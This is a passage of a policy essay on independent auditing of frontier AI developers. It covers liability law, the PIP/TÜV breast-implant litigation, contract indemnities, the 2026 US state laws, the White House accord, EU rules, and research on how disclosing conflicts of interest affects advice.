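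The players in these experiments did not run companies, and they played for small sums. Bartling and Fischbacher also removed the ordinary reasons for delegating, such as expertise and lack of time, which explain most real outsourcing. Their punishers knew exactly who had made each choice, whereas an AI user may never learn that a vendor was involved. The experiments are decent evidence that people sometimes delegate to avoid blame and that onlookers often blame them less when they do. They are much weaker evidence about courts, which can demand documents and hear witnesses. Claimants also have reasons to pursue the client, as the Kenyan moderators did with Meta.

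### The case for a named auditor

Thompson wants organisations to appoint overseers who monitor how the work is divided and who must answer if they fail to correct a known defect. He admits the irony of "creating more hands", but he would define their responsibilities precisely. They would need to be both independent and well informed, and he warns that these aims can conflict, because the people who know most about an organisation tend to depend on friends inside it. An evaluator who works at a developer's offices for months faces the same difficulty.

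An outside auditor can make it clearer who is responsible. If a developer tests its own model, its staff may have the only record of what they knew before the release. An auditor keeps a second record, which a court can compare with the first, and investigators can question people whose careers do not depend on the developer. In the photograph example, page 31 would be very useful to a claimant's lawyer, and without the specialist there might have been no written record of the gap.

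A record helps less if nobody is willing to connect it to a person. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to blame individuals. Its report described information that agencies had failed to share, but did not identify who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that this also weakened the commission's recommendations, because reformers could not tell which jobs to redesign.

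Britain and the United States have both tried naming the partner in charge of a company's audit. Since 2009, British partners have had to sign the audit report personally as well as for the firm. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found in 2013 that audit quality improved on several measures after the change, although fees also rose. The United States began requiring firms to name the partner in a public filing in 2017, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little sign in 2019 that this had changed audit quality. Signing personally may make partners more careful than being named in a filing does, or the British improvement may have had another cause.

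The American filing also names other accounting firms that did a substantial part of the work, so investors can see the subcontractors. International standards go further and make the lead auditor responsible for its opinion on a corporate group, even when other firms audited the subsidiaries. Under a similar rule, the audit firm in the photograph example could not defend its summary by saying that the biologists worked for someone else.

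### Duties a company cannot delegate

A company that chooses a competent contractor with reasonable care is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence. One exception is for duties the law calls non-delegable. A company may pay a contractor to perform one of these duties, but it remains liable if the contractor does it badly.

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed about three months after she had paid a mechanic to overhaul them, and she hit another car. The state's Supreme Court held her liable even though she had not been careless, because a driver cannot pass on the duty to maintain her brakes. The injured person could collect directly from the driver, who could then try to recover the money from the mechanic.

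The British Supreme Court applied the same idea to a school in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. The court held that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, because the girl was vulnerable and in the school's care, she had no control over whom the school used, and the school had handed over part of a duty it owed her.

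A claimant could argue that testing a dangerous model before release resembles maintaining brakes, since the developer creates the risk and the public has no say in who checks it. The comparison with the school is weaker, because the people a model might harm are not usually in the developer's care. Many claimants would need neither argument, because the developer itself decided to release the model, and a court can ask whether that decision was careless. A favourable outside report would be evidence that the developer took care, and some statutes may give it extra weight, but the decision would still be the developer's. Product liability can be stricter, because even a careful maker can be liable for a defective product. The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product.

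### What an auditor owes to people who did not hire it

An injured person may also want to sue the auditor. The client can sue under its contract if the work was poor, but others who relied on the audit have no contract with the auditor, and courts have been reluctant to help those who lost only money.

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), auditors had certified the accounts of a rubber importer and supplied 32 numbered copies for it to show to banks and other creditors. The accounts showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares relied on the accounts to lend it money and lost heavily when it collapsed. New York's highest court refused to hold the auditors liable for negligence alone. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He did allow a fraud claim to go to a new trial,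 because auditors who vouch for something they have no real basis for believing may be committing fraud.

Britain's highest court reached a similar result in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over. Caparo said it had relied on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had lost more than £400,000. The judges asked whether the loss was foreseeable, whether the auditor and the claimant had a close enough relationship, and whether it would be fair, just and reasonable to impose a duty. They ruled against Caparo because the law required the audit to help shareholders supervise the directors, not to help investors decide what to buy. An auditor might owe a duty to someone it knew would use its report for a particular transaction.

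An insurer that used a published AI evaluation to price a policy would face the same obstacle, unless the evaluator knew that this insurer would use it that way. Developers and evaluators could settle this by naming who may rely on a report.

Courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector had certified that a home-built light aircraft was fit to fly, and a passenger was hurt when it crashed. The English Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, though they had no contract. Cardozo's worry about limitless claims has less force here because an aircraft can injure only a limited number of people, but it might apply to an AI model with a billion users.

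### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

The closest parallel to a failed AI safety audit is a French case about breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with a cheap home-made gel instead of the medical silicone it had declared. It sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, leaving an estimated 400,000 victims, mostly in Latin America, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

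European law required PIP to obtain approval from a notified body, a private organisation that governments authorise to check medical devices. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose French sister company carried out audits as a subcontractor. TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules. The French medicines agency noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and then discovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010.

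PIP went into liquidation that year. A court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison, and he died in 2019. The women therefore had little to gain from suing PIP, and thousands sued TÜV instead. TÜV's lawyer suggested that the women had made it a scapegoat because it was solvent (Euronews (2021)). That was probably part of the reason, but TÜV could still have been at fault.

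The courts disagreed for a decade.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV and its subcontractor are liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | They are not liable, and women must return their compensation |
| February 2017 | European Union's Court of Justice | Notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise inspections, but must act on signs of trouble |
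| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | The 2015 decision cannot stand, and Paris must hear the case again |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | In a separate case, TÜV is liable to thousands of women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV is liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV was at fault, but Lyon must reconsider parts of several cases |

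TÜV argued in its defence that a notified body checks a manufacturer's procedures and does not test the implants themselves. This argument succeeded in court in Aix, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. TÜV could also reasonably claim to be a victim, since French courts had convicted PIP's managers of defrauding it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false documents and hid every trace of the other gel.

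But the records available to TÜV's auditors showed that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it was making. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but kept making implants, so it was almost certainly using something else. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that this mismatch should have led to surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud.

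According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the Cour de cassation held that the subcontractor should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked the raw-material records. On 25 May the Cour de cassation (2023) also faulted the subcontractor because its auditors had grown steadily closer to PIP, recommended keeping the certification, and signed final reports that played down the problems they found. This looks very much like the gradual slide that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction. The ruling also supports the case for signatures, although the subcontractor, not the individual auditors, was held responsible for them.

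The May decisions only partly favoured the women. The court rejected the Paris court's starting date of September 2006 because the suspicious purchases began earlier. In a separate decision that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) found that another appeal court had set the date too early. That court had held that TÜV's failings caused sales from April 2001, before there was anything for an auditor to notice. The fraud began in late 2002, and auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004.

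German courts applied the same European rules but did not always reach the same result. In June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a patient's claim for €40,000 because she had not shown that TÜV had reason to be suspicious. In a different case in 2020, the same court accepted that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that a patient could in principle sue one.

Compensation has come slowly. The 2021 ruling in Aix accepted claims from 13,456 women and awarded each a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in all. It rejected claims from another 6,205 whose documents did not show they had the certified model. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women were later awarded an average of €16,555 each. More than 13 years after the fraud was discovered, thousands of women were still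 waiting for individual medical assessments.

The Cour de cassation let an unusually wide range of claimants seek compensation, including women and distributors outside Europe, because it reasoned that a European safety mark inspires trust there too. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* warned notified bodies that they might owe damages well beyond their contracts, and that a manufacturer's fraud might not excuse them if a thorough inspection would have found it.

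AI evaluators may not carry the same liability as TÜV. The French courts relied on a duty of vigilance in European law, and most AI evaluators work under private agreements with no comparable duty. A government-approved AI auditor whose certificate a developer needed before release would be much closer to TÜV's position. TÜV's duty to investigate arose from records its auditors could see and checks they said they had made, so an evaluator could reduce its legal risk by asking for fewer documents and promising less. To prevent this, a law that made auditors liable would also have to specify what they must examine.

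### Who pays under the contract

A developer and its vendor can agree in advance on who will pay for a failure. A liability cap limits how much one can recover from the other, often to some multiple of the fee. An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses, including money the other party owes to people outside the contract.

Suppose a missed danger causes $40 million of harm. A court holds the developer and the vendor each liable to the victims for the full amount, and assigns 70% of it to the developer and 30% to the vendor. The victims collect from the developer first. The vendor can raise $15 million from its savings and insurance.

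| Contract term | Developer's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| No special term | $28 million | $12 million |
| Vendor's liability to developer capped at $500,000 | $39.5 million | $500,000 |
| Developer indemnifies vendor | $40 million | Nothing |
| Vendor indemnifies developer | $25 million | $15 million, and probably bankruptcy |

These figures are invented, but a real contract can undo a court's division of responsibility in the same way. A cap binds only the people who agreed to it, so in principle the victims could still sue the vendor directly. In Britain, a business also cannot use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

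A small non-profit has a strong case for an indemnity. Without one, a single lawsuit could destroy it, and it might refuse to test the most dangerous models. But an indemnity removes most of the financial penalty for careless work and gives the vendor another reason to stay on good terms with the client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long held that accountants are not independent if a client indemnifies them against their own negligence. British law lets a company agree to cap its auditor's liability, but shareholders must approve the cap and a court can raise it if it is unfairly low.

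The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows how an indemnity works among several companies. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson uses it as an example of many hands, since BP owned most of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. In 2014 a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. But BP had promised to cover Transocean's liability for pollution from the well, and the same judge had ruled in 2012 that the promise held even if Transocean had been grossly negligent. The promise did not cover punitive damages or civil penalties, so Transocean could still lose money through its own mistakes. An AI contract could similarly preserve some of the vendor's incentive to be careful by covering honest errors but not reckless ones.

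Outsiders can rarely see how an AI developer and its evaluator have divided liability, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI published deal with confidentiality and publication. If evaluators disclose their terms of work, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants, they should include any liability cap or indemnity, because readers need to know what an evaluator would lose by being wrong as well as what it was paid.

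## What the law requires of outside AI auditors

Developers and vendors have mostly settled the terms of outside checks by contract, but in 2026 American legislators began to write rules for these checks. Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits, California created a system for approving auditors, and Connecticut set up a pilot scheme. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require audits nationally. Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord. The European Union started earlier. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) has required annual audits of the largest online platforms since 2023, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for outside evaluation.

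| Regime | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What counts as independent? | Who sees the report? | What happens to a bad auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | No rule | No definition | A committee of the developer's board | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Depends on the licensing rules | Federal overseers | It works under a licence |
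| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | An independent third party | The act has reporting and publication rules | The act regulates developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (audits voluntary) | Developer | Developer, at market rates and never by result | No operational or management dependence on the client, and freedom from its control | SB 813 requires a yearly report on the auditor, not on each audit | The state can suspend or end its designation |
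| Connecticut pilot | Developer, from up to five approved organisations | Developer | Depends on state approval | A court, if the developer relies on the certificate | It needs state approval to certify |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | Developer, in practice | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The EU's AI Office | No penalty in the Code |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | Platform | No recent related consulting, no fee that depends on the result, ten-year limit | Regulators in full, the public with redactions | No licence to lose, but the platform can face a fine |

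In every row of the table, the audited company chooses its auditor and usually pays it too. Nobody has adopted the random assignment of auditors that Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. The regimes differ much more in what the auditor must check and who can act on the findings.

### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It describes four layers of checks. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, and an internal team makes sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the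 company fixes any problems.

The wording of the third layer limits what the auditor would find. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes it as having the auditor assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. For example, it might build a filter to catch questions about 50 known pathogens. If the filter catches all of them, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even if it would miss a question about a fifty-first. The auditor could still point out the gap, but nothing in the accord requires it to judge whether the controls are good enough.

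The board committee is a useful forum because directors can question executives and dismiss them, which METR cannot do. But the directors also owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and the accord does not require them to show the auditor's report to anyone else.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit,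 so signing a contract with an auditor by 31 December is enough. Anthropic could presumably point to its existing work with METR or Accenture, since the accord accepts an evaluator as well as an auditor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the administration. A company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could also face legal action, because American consumer law forbids deceptive claims. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of that law.

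Some of the sharpest criticism of the accord has come from auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules. According to the summary of his Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

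Both authors work for companies that sell audits, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance that Avani Desai, its chief executive, recommends. Stricter qualifications could bring such firms more work and keep out smaller evaluators that know the models better but hold no accreditation. Desai concedes that neither technical skill nor audit experience alone qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The complaint about undercutting is well founded, since plants in Gujarat could buy a pollution report for less than the measurements cost, and an honest auditor could not match that price.

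### Illinois requires the audit and California approves the auditor

Illinois was the third American state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

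The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only "large" frontier developers must be audited. California's 2025 frontier AI law, whose thresholds Illinois closely follows, defines these as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that trained an equally dangerous model would not have to be audited.

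A large developer must write and publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the subjects the framework must address, including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act. The audit has a firmer basis than it would under the accord, because the law fixes the subjects and a developer cannot leave one out. But the developer still writes the framework, so an auditor would count keeping a weak promise as compliance.

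Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. The law's rules on access and publication matter as much as the audit itself. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, a vendor needed OpenAI's permission to publish. In Illinois, publication of the audit results will depend on the law rather than the client's permission.

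California, by contrast, does not require anyone to undergo an audit, but it will decide which auditors deserve official recognition. The law, SB 813, came from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators cut the bill considerably, and in August they removed a state commission on AI safety standards that one draft would have created. The governor signed the reduced version on 9 September 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the bill failed, but that is true only of its more ambitious versions.

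The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day. If the agency takes until then, developers will have to commission their first Illinois audits before any auditor can hold a Californian designation.

SB 813 lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. OpenAI already promises its assessors the same, but that promise doesn't cover whether they are hired again. An IVO must also have no operational or management dependence on the client and must reach its conclusions free from the client's control. The statute doesn't limit the share of income that may come from one client or require a waiting period between consulting and auditing.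 The agency could add both rules. It could also be lenient, because the law requires it to consider whether an applicant meets the payment and independence conditions but does not clearly require every applicant to meet them.

An IVO can lose its designation for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in an audit report, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on its competence. These are good grounds, but they can be used only if someone notices the fault, and the law does not require the agency to repeat any of an auditor's work. In Gujarat, the threat of losing certification did little to deter auditors.

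SB 813 requires each IVO to report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any change in funding that bears on its independence. The IVO may redact the report but must describe what it removed and why. SB 813 does not require the IVO to publish what it found at a particular developer.

The scope of the audits also narrowed. The draft that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks of legal compliance. The enacted law covers only audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can explain how to culture a virus may fall outside that definition, even though the public could learn more from it.

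The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also bans unregistered people and companies from offering or carrying out AI audits. The coalition, an advocacy group, testified on both California bills and advised on the language of the Illinois one. A registry lets the state exclude dishonest auditors, but it can also discourage small research groups from examining models if they cannot tell whether their work counts as an audit.

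Virginia has not decided whether to license auditors. HB 797 directs a joint commission of the state legislature to study the question and recommend a law, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### What a certificate does in court

An injured person who sues a developer for negligence normally has to prove that the developer was careless. A certificate could make this harder to prove, and legislators have tried several ways of giving certificates legal effect.

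An early draft of SB 813 went furthest. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that it would have created a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care in claims for personal injury and property damage. If a developer's model held a certificate when the injury occurred, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the claimant produced evidence to the contrary.

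Claimants already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption would have mattered most to those with little direct evidence. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, when such accidents rarely happen to careful people, and a certificate could have blocked that inference. The effect would also have depended on how strong the courts took the presumption to be. A weak presumption disappears once the claimant produces some evidence of carelessness, while a strong one requires the claimant to persuade the court that the certificate was wrong. The developer and its auditor would hold most of the evidence needed for that.

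The law California enacted is much milder. If a developer underwent an audit that followed a recognised standard, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its AI. A court could probably have considered the audit anyway. Read literally, the provision also covers only whether an audit took place, not what the auditor found. A developer could therefore cite an audit that went badly, though a sensible claimant would then ask for the report.

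Connecticut's law falls between the two. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a developer certified by one of them could use the certificate in court to support its claim that it took care, but an injured person could still win.

The earlier example of a developer that added a photograph feature after a text-only audit shows the differences. Under the early Californian draft, the developer's lawyers would have presented the certificate and asked the court to presume that the developer had been careful. The victims could have replied that the certificate did not cover the new feature. They could also have used the warning on page 31 of the specialist's report as evidence of carelessness, but only if they had found out about it. Under the enacted law, the court would weigh the audit, including its narrow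 scope, along with all the other evidence.

A certificate that protects a company in court is worth buying even if nobody believes it, as with credit ratings that regulations reward. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs gives developers fewer chances to find a lenient one, but it also leaves honest developers with little choice. The Institute for Law & AI objects to the whole model because developers would choose and pay their certifiers, and it prefers compulsory insurance.

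### Outside evaluation under the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but does not require them to use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to using outside evaluators in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

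A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each serious risk, in addition to its own tests. It also agrees to give them enough access, information and time, and not to store or analyse their test material without permission. The restriction on test material addresses evaluators' worry that a developer will train on their questions.

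The Code allows a developer to skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. The second is when it searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second exception is reasonable in a field with so few specialists, but a developer may qualify for it because its terms were too poor to attract a suitable evaluator.

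The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office along with the developer's own account of the model. The office can ask further questions and ultimately fine the developer. Neither the accord nor SB 813 sends reports to a regulator with these powers. The public may get no more than a summary.

The Code's independence test is stricter on paper than California's because it mentions financial as well as operational and management dependence. Read strictly, it would exclude a small firm that gets half its income from one developer. But it sets no percentage threshold, and it does not cover dependence on developers for access, such as METR's.

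### What happened when the EU made platforms hire auditors

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the best available guide to how compulsory audits work in practice. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, covering its legal duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the wider risks its service creates. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. Regulators can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act.

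The independence rules are much more specific than any written so far for AI developers. An audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. If the 12-month rule applied to AI, a vendor could not test a developer's safeguards in March and certify them in September. Accenture, for example, would have to choose between red-teaming Anthropic's models and auditing that work.

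The rule allows auditors to sell unrelated services to the platforms they audit. Most of the largest platforms hired big accounting firms for the first round of audits. EY audited Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audits, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a small specialist. EY broke no rule, because its financial audits are not "related" services under Article 37. But an audit firm that offends a client over content moderation may risk losing a much larger contract.

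The platforms published the first audit reports in late November 2024. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion on the platform's compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditors passed most platforms on the large majority of their duties but failed them on at least one, so their overall opinions were negative.

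This much criticism weakens the idea that auditors always flatter the clients who pay them. The overall opinion is still a poor measure of how a platform behaves. A platform with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 unrelated duties would have only a 36% chance of passing them all (0.98^50). A platform can also get the same overall opinion for missing one form as for ignoring threats to children, so a reader has to look at the separate conclusions.

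Critics have found more serious faults in how the auditors reached those conclusions. The law uses words such as "timely" and "diligent" without giving numbers, and auditors often judged a platform by the platform's own interpretation of them. On the hardest duty, assessing the risks a service creates for society, auditors could more easily confirm that the platform had followed a procedure than judge whether its conclusions were right. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, but it left readers without an independent view where they most needed one.

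*Taming the Few* (Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2021), written while the DSA was still a draft, warned that audit firms would compete for so few very large platforms that they could come to depend on them. The audit reports published so far can neither confirm nor refute this, because no second team has repeated an audit. The warning applies more strongly to frontier developers, because there are even fewer of them.

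The DSA has stronger rules for what follows an audit. A platform that receives anything short of a positive opinion has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations and why it rejects any of them. It must send this report and the audit in full to the Commission and a national regulator, and publish both, with redactions, within three months of the audit. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, a platform under the DSA cannot choose which rejected recommendations to explain in public.

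The Commission still does its own investigations alongside the audits. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the DSA, after an investigation it had opened before the first audits began. Auditors have some reason to be careful, because the Commission, which has legal powers, also reads their reports and may later contradict them. But Article 37 sets up no licensing body that could bar an auditor who turns out to be wrong.

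### The objection to many sets of rules

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter to its sponsor two weeks before the governor signed the bill. The group argued that California was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit, and that a state scheme could diverge from the international standards companies already follow. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which have an interest in fewer obligations, and EY, which sells audits.

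The alliance also argued that voluntary audits would not stay voluntary. If a court may consider that a company had an audit, a company without one may look careless, and lawyers will advise their clients to buy one as a precaution. The alliance wanted the law to rule out the inference that a company without an audit was careless. SB 813 says that nobody is liable solely for failing to meet a standard, but it does not stop a claimant from pointing out that a developer never had an audit. The alliance is probably right that companies would feel pressure to buy audits, though many relying parties would welcome that pressure.

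Its complaint about qualifications is similar to Desai's. The law does not require an IVO to have any minimum experience, accreditation or independently tested methods, yet official approval will impress customers and courts. The alternatives it prefers, risk management programmes and impact assessments, would leave companies to judge themselves.

Lawyers disagree about how fragmented the state laws are. Levi and colleagues call them an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that they follow a common model, because Illinois, New York and California share most of their definitions and thresholds. Illinois also bars its cities and counties from adding AI rules of their own. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere if they also meet its own requirements.

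The overlap is harder to remove when the regimes require different assessments. An auditor for the accord checks whether controls work as intended, an Illinois auditor checks compliance with a statute, and an evaluator under the European Code tests what a model can do. One report is unlikely to cover all three. Each extra report also takes time from a small number of specialists, who might find more by examining one model thoroughly than by filling in several forms about it. Rules that fix a testing method now could also preserve a bad one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

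A single federal law would address much of the complaint about conflicting state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management. It would combine the compulsory audit that Illinois has with official approval of auditors, which California is setting up, and would also require the IVOs to report to federal overseers. Developers would still typically choose and pay their IVOs, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

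The bill's prospects looked poor in the autumn. Duball reported on 30 September that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

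## Ways to separate the auditor's pay from the result

Some remedies for auditors' conflicts of interest still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, and only try to limit the harm, while others have someone else choose or pay. Changing who pays solves only part of the problem, because a developer can also influence an auditor through consulting work, jobs, access to models and control over publication.

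### Fees that do not depend on the finding

The simplest rule forbids a fee that rises or falls with the result. OpenAI, California and the European Union have adopted this rule for some outside checks, but it does not address the auditor's hope of being hired again. American accountants had long banned such fees for audits, so the ban already applied to Arthur Andersen when it audited Enron.

A fixed term would protect an auditor better. If a developer had to appoint its auditor for three years and could not dismiss it early without explaining why to a regulator, an auditor that wrote a harsh report in the first year would have little reason to fear losing the work until the third. It would then have to worry about renewal, unless the law made the term non-renewable.

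Another option is to stop managers from choosing the auditor who judges their work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed American companies to have a committee of independent directors hire, pay and oversee the auditor. This arrangement suits AI safety less well than financial accounts. The directors represent the shareholders, whom false accounts would mislead, but most of the people a model might harm own no shares in the developer.

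### How disclosing a conflict can make advice worse

Disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest leaves them in place and relies on readers to allow for them. *The Limits of Transparency*, by Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, notes that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. It costs little, and nobody has to give up business.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. In it, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either advisors or estimators. The advisors examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an advisor's written suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accuracy.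 Some advisors also earned more when their estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one group, estimators saw a note in large bold type disclosing this conflict.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors also gave private estimates and earned money for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far each advisor exaggerated.

| How the advisor earned more | Average advice | Advice minus the advisor's private estimate |
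|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 either way |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Cain and colleagues found that disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration, and that people did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. They suggest that advisors may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, and may also exaggerate more because they expect people to discount the advice.

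A warning may also do little to protect the reader. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the American population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted a high answer, and others that it came from a person who wanted a low one. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

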